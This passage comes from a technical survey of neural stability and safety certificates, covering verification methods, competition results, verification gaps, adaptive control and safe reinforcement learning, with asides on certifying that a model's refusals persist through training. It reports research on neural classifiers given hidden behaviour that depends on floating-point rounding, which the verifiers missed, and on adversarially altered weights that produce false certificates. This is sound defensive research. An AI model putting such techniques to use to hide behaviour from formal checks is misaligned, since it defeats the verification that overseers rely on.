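The verifier has less to check if V has a form that always satisfies some of the conditions. In the hand-worked example, V was positive for every c above zero, which left only one condition to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do the same with two kinds of network.

An *input-convex network* is one whose output is a convex function of its input. The designer achieves this by forbidding negative weights between its layers. If h is such a network, they can set

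V(x) = max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + ε(|x1| + |x2|)

for a small positive ε. The first part is never negative and the second is positive everywhere except at zero, so V is positive wherever it should be. Convexity also means that each sublevel set is a single region without holes. This is a real restriction, because the true region of attraction may have a more complicated shape.

A *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network* is built from a network G that cannot shrink or stretch distances too much. In the main experiments, the distance between G(x) and G(y) is always between 0.5 and 2 times the distance between x and y. The output V is half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), so it lies between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance of x from the equilibrium at x = 0, whatever weights the training produces.

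The table gives averages for the pendulum over five runs. "Area" is the size of the certified region of attraction before it is enlarged, and a round is one pass of training and verification.

| Form of V | Rounds | Area | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.4 | 40 | 243 s |
| Input-convex network | 5.4 | 50 | 239 s |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 1 | 132 | 259 s |
| Quadratic formula | 1 | 60 | 159 s |

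The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network passed verification on the first attempt every time and certified by far the largest area. It saved no time overall, because it is slower to train and its squared terms make the optimisation problem harder. Input-convex networks brought little benefit here, and a variant with a squared term failed certification in one of its five runs.

The last row shows that the classical approach is still competitive with neural certificates when there are two state variables. A plain quadratic V, with no network, was the fastest and certified a larger area than the ordinary and input-convex networks. On the steering problem, its average certified area after enlargement was 56, compared with 24 for the best network.

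### Training on the bounds themselves

Training on counterexamples pushes a network to satisfy the conditions, but not to be easy to verify. Li and colleagues list this as a weakness of the standard loop, along with its need for carefully chosen starting weights. *Certified training* addresses the verification problem by using the verifier's bounds in the loss.

The difference shows up in the worked example. On the box where x1 and x2 run from 0.5 to 1, the crude lower limit on the decrease in V is

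0.1875 − 1 + 0.25(0.75c − 1)

A learner that raises this limit until it is positive has to push c above about 5.67, much higher than the 16/9 that the Lyapunov condition needs. This excludes some valid certificates, but the verifier can easily prove the one the learner reaches. For example, c = 6 passes with a single calculation, while c = 4 needed the box to be split.

For neural networks, the learner can differentiate through the whole calculation of the bounds because it consists of ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication. Li and colleagues keep a list of boxes that cover the state space and split those on which the bound does not become positive. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

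*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification step. The method computes a lower limit on B over the entire unsafe set and an upper limit over the entire initial set, and penalises the network if either has the wrong sign. The remaining condition is that B decreases along the system's motion wherever B = 0. Because this boundary moves as the network changes, the method splits the state space at each training step, discards every piece in which B cannot be zero, and checks the condition on the rest. When the total loss reaches zero, the network is a proved barrier certificate.

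Set-based training succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 systems with two to nine state variables. Its average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL was slower on nine of the systems. On one with eight variables, it averaged 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs, while set-based training averaged 1.0 second. But on one of the two-variable systems, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

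The perfect success rate depends on tuning, because zero loss is a proof but training is not guaranteed to reach it. Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose a suitable, very small network as the certificate for each system. When they tried twelve combinations of network and splitting settings on the system that took 19 seconds, none succeeded in every run and eight never succeeded.

### Checking only the corners

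The largest systems in this literature are *monotone*, meaning that increasing any part of the present state never decreases any part of the next one. Traffic is a typical example, since adding cars to one stretch of road does not reduce the number of cars elsewhere a moment later.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses monotonicity to avoid most of the search. Its barrier B is a network whose output never falls when the state variables rise. Consider a cell of the state space with lowest corner a and highest corner b. If B(a) is above the safety threshold, B is above it throughout the cell, and there is nothing to check. Otherwise, simulating one step from b is enough. Every other state in the cell is at or below b, so its next state is at or below b's next state, and B is no higher there. If B is below the threshold after a step from b, it is therefore below the threshold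 after a step from anywhere in the cell.

The method certified a network of coupled oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator queries. A traffic network with 1,000 variables took 542 seconds, and a biological model of the same size took almost four hours. Two competing methods failed on a population model with only three variables.

These results rest on two strong assumptions: the system must be monotone, and making an unsafe state larger must never make it safe. Neither is likely to hold for a model in training. Suppose two weights should add up to 1, and training minimises half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. Starting from (0, 0), the second weight moves to 0.1. Starting from (1, 0), where the sum is already correct, it stays at 0. A larger first weight has led to a smaller second one, so even this two-weight problem isn't monotone. Any system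 can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system tracks only upper and lower limits on the state, and these can drift far apart.

### Certificates written by language models

Methods other than gradient training can also propose certificates. The proposer needn't be reliable, because the verifier checks every proposal. Cao and colleagues ask a language model to write the certificate as a formula and, for systems with inputs, to write the controller too.

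Their program first tests the formula on sampled states and sends any failure back to the language model. It then breaks the certificate's conditions into separate claims and sends most of them to SMT solvers, with 30 seconds for each. Claims the solvers can't settle go to Lean, a proof assistant. A second language model agent writes the proof, and a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. If the proof fails, the agent receives the error and tries again, but it cannot change the claim it has to prove.

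One of their systems shows why both kinds of checker are useful. It has two state variables and a cosine in its dynamics, and the proof must cover the infinite plane. The language model proposed the barrier 1 − x1² − x2² and a controller. SMT solvers proved three of the four claims within the time limit. They failed on the fourth because Z3 doesn't support cosines, dReal needs a bounded region, and a third solver, cvc5, ran out of time. The agent proved that claim in Lean on its third attempt, using only some algebra and the fact that 1 + cos(x1) is never negative.

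The full program verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, compared with 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean. Lean was much slower, however. When Cao and colleagues reran the checks on the 81 finished certificates, the SMT solvers took an average of 1.65 seconds on the polynomial systems they could verify, and Lean took an average of 512 seconds. Of 26 claims whose first Lean proof had failed, the agent eventually proved 21 when given detailed, structured error messages, but only one when told just that the attempt had failed.

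FOSSIL 2.0 could accept 49 of these systems and verified 8 under its own conditions. Five of those 8 also passed a stricter check that allowed no tolerance and no excluded ball. The language model program verified 38 of the same 49. These results depend heavily on which systems are tested, since FOSSIL succeeded in every run on 10 of the 13 systems that Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose. The other tools in Cao and colleagues' comparison verified two systems that the language model program could not.

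Machine-written proofs help most when the certificate is short and the property is easy to state exactly, as with the cosine system. A certificate about refusals would need an exact definition of a harmful request, which a better proof writer can't supply. Cao and colleagues' benchmark also contains few large systems, since only 25 of its 105 have five or more state variables.

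## How can a verified certificate still be wrong?

A certificate that passes verification may still not hold for the system it was made for. The verifier may have skipped some states, or the system in the proof may differ from the deployed one. A *verification gap* is a difference between what a proof establishes and what is true of the deployed system.

### Random states instead of all states

Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that even a training loss of zero covers only the sampled states. Some losses don't guarantee that the certificate's conditions hold at those states either. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (Binny, Anand and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot's motion, a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate together from human demonstrations. Its loss rewards states that satisfy a condition by a wide margin, so a wide margin at one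 state can cancel a violation at another.

They therefore add a statistical check based on *conformal prediction*, which uses a fresh random sample to put an upper bound on how often something fails. They draw new states at random and score each one by its worst violation of the five Lyapunov and barrier conditions. The certificate passes if a sufficiently high quantile of the scores is at or below zero. They can then conclude, with confidence set to at least 99%, that a randomly drawn state satisfies all the conditions with a probability also set to at least 99%. In the simplest version of this test, 459 random states without a violation are enough, by the same calculation that gave 299 refusals for 95% confidence.

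The Lyapunov and barrier theorems require the conditions to hold at every relevant state, and a system may reach an unsafe state through the 1% where they fail. For the earlier system x(next) = 0.5x + x³, with starting states |x| ≤ 0.71 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 1, the proposed barrier B = x² − 0.51 has the right sign on both sets. The no-crossing condition fails only when |x| is between about 0.7106 and 0.7141, which is 0.35% of the states between −1 and 1. The barrier therefore meets a 99% requirement, but a system that starts at 0.71 passes 1 on its seventh step.

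A larger sample could support a stricter requirement, such as 99.9%, but another barrier could meet it and still fail in a smaller region. Every escaping trajectory must pass through a state where the condition fails, so the failures matter far more than their share of the space suggests. Binny and colleagues write that a robot inside the barrier's safe region has a formal guarantee of safe navigation, but their theorem supports only a weaker claim about a randomly drawn state.

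The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are statistical, while a competing polynomial method gives absolute ones. But its method is more flexible. It learned all eight handwriting motions in the main comparison, while the polynomial method gave no satisfactory result on two of them, where the human demonstrations were unsafe.

A random sample would be even weaker evidence for a certificate over a model's weights, because gradient descent doesn't visit points in weight space at random. The certificate's condition could hold at nearly every point and still fail along the path that training takes.

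### The hole around the equilibrium

When a verifier skips a small ball around the equilibrium, it proves at most *practical stability*, meaning the system gets close to the equilibrium and stays close, but may never converge to it.

Suppose each step doubles x when |x| ≤ 0.01, and otherwise halves x and then moves it 0.015 further from zero. V = x² falls whenever |x| is above 0.03, so a verifier that skips |x| ≤ 0.05 will find nothing wrong. But the system settles at 0.03 or −0.03 unless it starts at exactly zero.

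Ledesma Martin and Pauli state in a remark that their check leaves out a ball around the equilibrium and does not establish convergence. The proposition they use to compute certified regions guarantees that every trajectory starting in the region converges, but it assumes that V decreases at every state except the equilibrium. Their check doesn't show this inside the ball, so the regions they report have a weaker guarantee than the proposition describes.

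The check alone doesn't prove even practical stability, because it doesn't rule out a state inside the ball jumping far away. One remedy is to limit how much a step can stretch distances. If the equilibrium stays where it is and a step stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, a state within 0.05 of the equilibrium lands within 0.15 of it. The engineer can then look for a sublevel set that contains all those landing points and lies inside the verified region.

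This gap would matter less for refusals than for a pendulum, because a behaviour can survive training even if the weights never converge, but the invariance argument would still have to cover the ball.

### Proofs about an imitation

Verifiers need a mathematical description of the system, and researchers sometimes simplify that description to suit the verifier. The team behind the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN did this when it proposed the LSNC-ReLU benchmark for VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. The benchmark is about the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. The team replaced the quadrotor's equations, which contain trigonometric functions, with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. Each task is to determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold on a ring of states between two levels of the Lyapunov function V. According to Ladner and colleagues, two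 tools settled all 80 tasks in 2026, proving 68 and refuting 12, but the proofs are about the imitation network rather than the original equations.

To transfer such a proof to the original equations, an engineer needs a number e such that the network's next state is never more than e away from the true one. The average error on test data isn't enough, because the limit has to hold at every state in the region, under the controls used there. The engineer also needs a number L that limits how much V can change per unit of distance. V at the true next state is then at most L × e higher than V at the network's next state, so the proof carries over wherever V falls by more than L × e under the network.

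Near the equilibrium this fails for any fixed e, because the fall in V shrinks to zero. Suppose the network computes 0.5x + x³, and the true next state can differ from its prediction by up to 0.01. From x = 0.5, the network predicts 0.375, so the true state still moves towards zero. From x = 0.01, the network predicts 0.005, but the true next state could be 0.015. The engineer can then prove only that the system comes within about 0.02 of zero. Finding e also means bounding the original equations, including their sines and cosines, over the whole region, which the imitation was supposed to avoid.

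The linear limits that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use are safer, because they are guaranteed to contain every next state that the original equations allow. But those equations only approximate a real pendulum's continuous motion. They advance the pendulum in steps of 0.05 seconds, each at its current velocity. The pendulum in the proof also has a mass of exactly 0.15 kg.

A developer who wants to certify training already has the exact rule as code, so the remaining question is whether the computer runs it as the mathematics describes.

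### Arithmetic that rounds

Computers usually store a network's numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 is 101 when added from left to right, but 100 if the 100 comes first. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

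In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound what the deployed network produces. To demonstrate this, they built digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one numerical precision and 0.11% in another. All ten verifier set-ups the researchers tried, including versions of the technique behind alpha-beta-CROWN, missed the hidden behaviour in the two hardest tests.

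One of those two tests is mainly of theoretical interest, because its hidden behaviour didn't appear in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. In the other, the precision test, the behaviour did change, almost completely.

A certificate checked in exact arithmetic can still be wrong about the deployed network, because that network rounds. Interval bounds are sound if the deployed computation is deterministic and the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. But the proof then applies only to that set-up, and might no longer hold if the processor or batch size changes.

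In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tests how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. The certifiers in this work calculate a limit on how much a classifier's scores can change per unit of change in the image. Suppose the top class leads by 2 points, the lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit, and the image may change by up to 0.3 units. The lead then shrinks by at most 1.5 points, so the answer can't change. One such certifier computes in exact fractions, and its developers formally verified the program itself. Murray still found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested.

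These were extreme cases, in which the permitted change to the image was at most about two millionths. At the standard limits, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images. The results were worse when Murray acted as an adversary and altered the weights. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those approvals were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 approvals, or 7.9%, were false.

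Rounding seems to be a minor gap for normally trained networks of this kind but a serious one for weights from an untrusted source. Murray also repairs the certifier by computing a limit on the total rounding error and requiring the top class to lead by that much more. The repaired certifier rejects every false certificate found in the experiments, takes milliseconds per image and loses relatively few certificates, except on the colour photographs. A proof assistant checked the theory behind it, but the program that runs is a separate, unverified Python implementation.

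In training, rounding affects the weight updates as well as the outputs. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. A proof that a set of weights is invariant would have to allow for the difference between the exact update and the computed one at every step.

### When verifiers disagree

Rounding also led the organisers of VNN-COMP to change their rules in 2026. They used to accept a counterexample that satisfied the task's conditions within a small tolerance. But this tolerance changed the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another "refuted" the looser version, and both could count as correct.

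Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the input conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that reported a proof. For example, this applies to an output of 0.99995 when a violation requires at least 1. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference environment also rounds.

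The competition also provides some evidence about plain errors in verifiers. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN came first with one wrong answer. Vibecheck, which its developers created over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with none. NeuralSAT came fourth with 94 wrong answers, and a new tool called Agate had 955 after a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

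These counts probably understate the number of false proofs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers can usually expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, so ACT's result could be a real advance or could include false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require each tool to supply a proof that others can check.

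### How large a network can be

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or about 94%. A task counts as unsettled if the tool ran out of time or gave no usable answer. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor stability) | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 | about 27 s |
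| cersyve (safety certificates) | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 | about 90 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 s |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 s |
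| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 min on average |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than a network's size. The tool proved every property of the largest network, VGGNet16, and none for the traffic sign networks, which are far smaller. The VGGNet16 tasks concern small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas a control certificate has to hold throughout a region of states. The designers of cersyve stress this difference, and their systems have only two to six state variables.

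Longer time limits help only up to a point. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 tasks for a newer benchmark, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, even though the networks had been trained with methods designed to make such proofs possible. For one network, it timed out on 14% of the tasks.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion weights, 58 times as many as VGGNet16 and two million times as many as the largest cersyve network. Murray notes that recent work has applied the faster, Lipschitz-based check to models with billions of weights. But that check covers small numerical changes to the input of a model with fixed weights, and rewording a request is not a small numerical change.

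The competition includes one benchmark about text, safeNLP, which shows how far current practice is from verifying a chatbot. It covers medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. The verifier checks only a classifier of about 4,000 weights that takes those numbers as input. For each sentence, the designers generate variants with the same meaning and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

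The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks and found 662 of the properties false. A false result may be due to a point in the box that matches no real sentence. A proof applies only inside the box, so it may not cover a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate, and it doesn't verify the language model itself.

### Barriers with corners

ReLU networks create a further problem for barrier certificates in continuous time. The standard condition uses the barrier's slope at the boundary of the safe set, but a ReLU network consists of linear pieces and has no well-defined slope where two pieces meet. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier methods that simply assign the ReLU function a slope at its kink.

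A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let the safe set be h(x) ≥ 0, with

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This is equivalent to h(x) = x, whose slope is 1 everywhere. But if a program assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at its kink, as is common, it computes a slope of 0 for h at x = 0. If x is falling at a rate of 1, the check at that point multiplies the computed slope by the velocity, gets zero and passes, although the system is about to leave the safe set.

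Ren and colleagues avoid this by working with the flat pieces. On each piece, h has a constant slope w, and their test uses the product w·f(x), where f(x) is the system's velocity. Under mild assumptions about its shape, they prove that the safe set is invariant exactly when this product is at least zero at every boundary point of every piece that the boundary properly runs along. At a corner where several such pieces meet, the velocity must pass the test for each of them. In the example, the piece x ≥ 0 has slope 1, so the product is −1 and the method correctly rejects the certificate.

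Discrete-time barriers don't need slopes, so a certificate about training steps would avoid this particular problem.

### Why refutation matters

The condition in that theorem is both necessary and sufficient, so if a certificate fails at even one boundary point, the set is not invariant. Earlier methods used conditions that a good certificate could fail, or that could not be checked exactly, so after a failed check the engineer didn't know whether to retrain the network or find a better verifier.

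Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained certificates for systems with two to six state variables. They proved 17 valid and refuted the other 7. The best earlier method they compared against verified 5, and on the rest it either gave no answer or ran out of memory. Their method still takes a lot of computing time. Checking a certificate with 24 neurons for a six-variable system took about 8,000 times as long as checking one with 32 neurons for a two-variable system.

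Seven of 24 trained certificates were false, which is a good reason not to assume that an inconclusive check nearly succeeded. A refutation is easier to trust than a proof, since anyone can evaluate w·f(x) at the point where the certificate fails. A refutation doesn't mean that the system is unsafe, but it gives the learner a specific state to train on.

For a certificate over weights, the counterexample would be weights in the set S and a batch of data that moves them out of S in a training step. A developer could replay that step and test whether the model still refuses.

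## Do certificates in control survive when the controller keeps learning?

The certificates described so far apply to systems whose rules stay the same. A controller that keeps learning changes those rules as it runs, so a proof about the controller may not hold after it changes. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace work on this problem to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots for aircraft that fly in very different conditions. In *adaptive control*, the controller adjusts its own settings during operation to handle unknowns in the system. A single certificate can cover both the system and the adjustment.

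### One certificate for the system and the learning

Suppose x is an error that the controller should bring to zero, and it changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the control input and a is an unknown constant. If a is above zero, the error grows unless the controller acts. An engineer who knew a could set u = −(a + k)x for some positive k, which would give dx/dt = −kx and shrink the error to zero. The adaptive controller uses an estimate â instead, and keeps updating it:

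u = −(â + k)x

dâ/dt = γx²

The constant γ sets the learning speed. The certificate is

V = x²/2 + (a − â)²/(2γ)

so it counts the mistake in the estimate as well as the error x. Under this control, dx/dt = −kx + (a − â)x, and the two parts of V change at these rates:

- x²/2 changes at the rate −kx² + (a − â)x².
- (a − â)²/(2γ) changes at the rate −(a − â)x².

The terms containing the unknown a cancel, leaving dV/dt = −kx². We can't compute V, because it contains a, but the proof only requires that V never rises, which keeps x and â bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the integral of kx² over all time is finite, and x must approach zero.

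In an example with a = 3, k = 1 and γ = 1, the system starts from x = 1 and â = 0. The controller's response is far too weak at first, so the error grows to about 2.24 before falling to zero. The estimate settles at about 4.24, although the true value is 3. V drops from 5 to 0.76 and stays there.

So the controller succeeds without learning the right value. Only the error x changes the estimate, so the estimate stops changing once x has gone to zero. For the estimate to reach the true value, the system needs *persistent excitation*, which *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines as a lower limit on how much the signals vary in every time window of some fixed length. In this example, the total of x² over each window would have to stay above a fixed positive number, which can't happen if x goes to zero. *Connections Between Adaptive Control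 and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient for the estimates to converge. Engineers can often meet it by giving the system varied commands to follow.

A proof about x is more useful than a proof about â for showing that a behaviour persists, because users care what a model does, not which weights it ends up with. But the certificate allowed the error to more than double along the way. It does limit x to at most 3.16 here, but an engineer could calculate that number only from a known limit on a. A guarantee that a model will eventually refuse harmful requests would be of little use if its behaviour could first get worse by an unknown amount.

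### Why the terms cancel

The update rule dâ/dt = γx² was derived from the certificate V. It was chosen to cancel the term in dV/dt that could make V increase. Engineers had first tried a method closer to ordinary neural network training. The "MIT rule" of 1958 adjusted the controller's settings by gradient descent on the squared error, and it could make a system unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the settings. In the 1960s researchers began to derive update rules from Lyapunov functions instead. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that a rule of this kind can also be written as gradient descent, but on a loss that takes the system's dynamics into account.

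The cancellation also depends on the system being linear in the unknown a. The error in the estimate then enters as (a − â)x, which is the unknown error multiplied by a quantity the controller can measure. If the system contained sin(ax) instead of ax, the leftover term would be sin(ax) − sin(âx), and no such simple update would cancel it. A neural network is linear in its trained weights if training changes only the last layer, because the output is then a weighted sum of fixed features. Training every layer breaks this linearity because weights in different layers multiply one another.

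For systems with several state variables, Annaswamy and Fradkov give a version of the same proof with more assumptions. The controller must measure the whole state. Some fixed setting of the controller must produce the desired behaviour, even if nobody knows that setting. The engineer must also know the sign of the input's effect, because a controller that pushes the wrong way would learn to push harder in that direction.

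Small departures from these assumptions can matter. If a constant outside force d acts on the example, so that dx/dt = ax + u + d, the error can no longer stay at zero, and because dâ/dt = γx² is never negative, the estimate keeps rising without limit. By the early 1980s researchers had recognised that the original update rules did not ensure robustness to disturbances or to dynamics missing from the model. They modified the rules or required persistent excitation, which could keep the signals bounded and the errors proportional to the disturbance, even if the unknown a drifts over time.

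### Checking each new policy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a controller, called a *policy*, through trial and error. Annaswamy and Fradkov say stability proofs for such controllers are difficult and rare. Two lines of work use Lyapunov functions to keep the final policy and every intermediate one safe.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with a rough model of the system and a policy that works in a small region. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error band. Their practical method repeats these steps:

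1. Improve the policy by gradient descent, with a penalty for breaking the Lyapunov condition.
2. Find the largest sublevel set of V in which V falls under the new policy for every outcome inside the error band.
3. Within that set, try the action whose result is most uncertain, provided that the next state is sure to stay in the set.
4. Add the measurement to the model, which narrows the error band.

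The gradient descent in step 1 doesn't have to preserve safety, because the check in step 2 determines where the new policy can be used. If the safe set has shrunk, the program can go back to the previous policy.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set found after every update lies inside the new policy's true region of attraction. This requires the error band to contain the truth for all states and actions at once. It also requires someone to supply V, and known limits on how sharply the system and the policies respond to small changes. These limits let a check on a grid of states cover the states in between. For example, if every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, and the change in V per step varies by at most 5 per unit of distance, then V has to fall by more than 0.05 at each grid point.

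The experiment used a simulated pendulum and a policy network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The starting model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the certified region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, the theoretical error band was so wide that learning would have been slow, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed it at two standard deviations. They acknowledge that this gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, not for all states jointly. The theorem's guarantee for the whole region therefore doesn't apply to the experiment.

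*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) restricts the update itself. The property is a limit on expected total cost. In the main test, a vehicle crosses a grid of 625 cells and may pass through at most five obstacles on average.

Suppose the current policy expects to hit 3 obstacles on a trip of 50 steps. It has 2 to spare, or 0.04 per step. Let L(x) be the number of obstacles that the current policy expects to hit from cell x onwards, plus 0.04 for each remaining step. At the start, L is 3 + 2 = 5. The new policy may be any policy that satisfies this condition in every cell:

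cost in this cell + expected L in the next cell ≤ L in this cell

Adding up these inequalities along a trip shows that the new policy's expected total is at most 5. The program then calculates a new L from the new policy and repeats the process. Chow and colleagues prove that if one policy meets the limit, the next one does too, so by induction every later policy meets it. This proves that the property persists through learning, but the proof requires exact calculations and a complete map of the grid, including the chance that a move goes wrong. The limit also applies only to the average, so a policy could still hit many obstacles on a few trips.

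In planning tests with a full map, the method stayed within the limit at every obstacle density tested. A common alternative that only penalises violations began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. Chow and colleagues also built versions that use neural networks and learn without the map. Once these found a safe policy, all later policies in the tests were safe too. The argument that this should happen depends on the networks' estimates having low errors, which nobody verified. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, object that such algorithms perform well but include no way to check whether a learned policy is correct.

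A follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), extends the approach to continuous actions. One version moves the policy's weights back to the nearest setting that satisfies the Lyapunov constraints, and another corrects the actions.

### Retraining an ordinary neural controller

Most neural certificates have no such link to the training rule. A verifier proves that V falls at every step under one particular controller. If an engineer retrains that controller, the proof does not cover the new version. V may still be valid for it, but someone has to prove that.

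Current methods often avoid this problem by finishing all learning first. In Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, the engineer collects data, identifies the system, trains one controller with one Lyapunov function, and verifies the pair. Nothing adapts once the system is running. Hu, Liu and Wang assume that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions, so the unknown weights again enter linearly.

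An old proof can still hold after a small enough change if the engineer treats the change as a disturbance. For the earlier system x(next) = 0.5x + x³, the state stays within |x| ≤ 0.6 under any push of up to 0.084. If retraining changes the controller's output by no more than that at every state in this range, the state still can't leave it. This argument requires a proved limit on the difference between the two networks' outputs, which tools such as ReluDiff can compute. For larger changes, researchers have tried to repair the certificate, check only the part that matters in the near term, or reduce the computation needed for a new proof.

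### Repair from violations

Yu and colleagues assume that the system's equations are unknown. Their monitor checks the system as it runs and flags any state that is unsafe or violates a condition on the barrier certificate. They then retrain the controller and the certificate on the flagged states. A second version of the monitor predicts violations.

They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others, using a controller and barrier trained with an existing method. The table gives averages over 50 further runs. "Safe" is the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe set, and the last column is the share of time the barrier's no-crossing condition held.

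| Method | Flagged states | Safe | Condition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrain on unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Monitor the certificate too | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, few warnings | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |
| Predictive monitor, many warnings | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.67% |

Although the certificate was invalid, it identified better training data than the collisions alone. With the predictive monitor, training on 146 flagged states helped more than training on 878 unsafe ones. But the repaired barrier still failed its condition more than 8% of the time, so it doesn't prove safety. Yu and colleagues say they can't guarantee that a repaired policy is correct, or even better than the original, although they never saw one get worse. They recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

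### Verifying only the near future

A system visits only a tiny part of its state space, so checking the certificate everywhere wastes most of the effort. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead checks the certificate during operation, and only for states the system could reach soon.

At each step, their monitor calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed period, given known limits on the controller's commands. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system carries on. Otherwise, the monitor finds the nearby boundary of the barrier and verifies the network's linear pieces there. If a piece fails verification, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller. They prove that this gives a valid guarantee for that period, provided each check finishes before the next observation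 arrives.

The test case was one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Checks up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. A conventional verifier needed 253 seconds for a barrier with four layers of 8 neurons, and did not finish within two hours for one with eight layers of 16. On that larger barrier, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

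The monitor doesn't need access to the controller's weights, so it should remain usable after retraining as long as the new controller respects the same command limits, though Henzinger and colleagues didn't test this. Each guarantee soon expires, however. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the fail-safe may act too late if the system is already close to the edge of the safe set.

### Reusing parts of an old proof

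Two versions of a network often behave similarly, so a proof about one should help verify the other. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool based on this idea. It works with any branch-and-bound verifier, including those that split a problem by whether a certain ReLU is on or off.

IVAN saves the list of splits from the old proof, drops those that helped little, and starts the new proof from the pieces that remain. In the paper's small example, the first proof took 9 bound calculations. The proof for the updated network took 5 when it reused all the splits and 3 when it dropped the unhelpful ones.

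This is sound because the pieces together cover every input whatever the weights are, and IVAN proves each piece again for the new network. It uses the old proof only to choose which pieces to start with. If the proof fails on a piece, IVAN splits that piece further.

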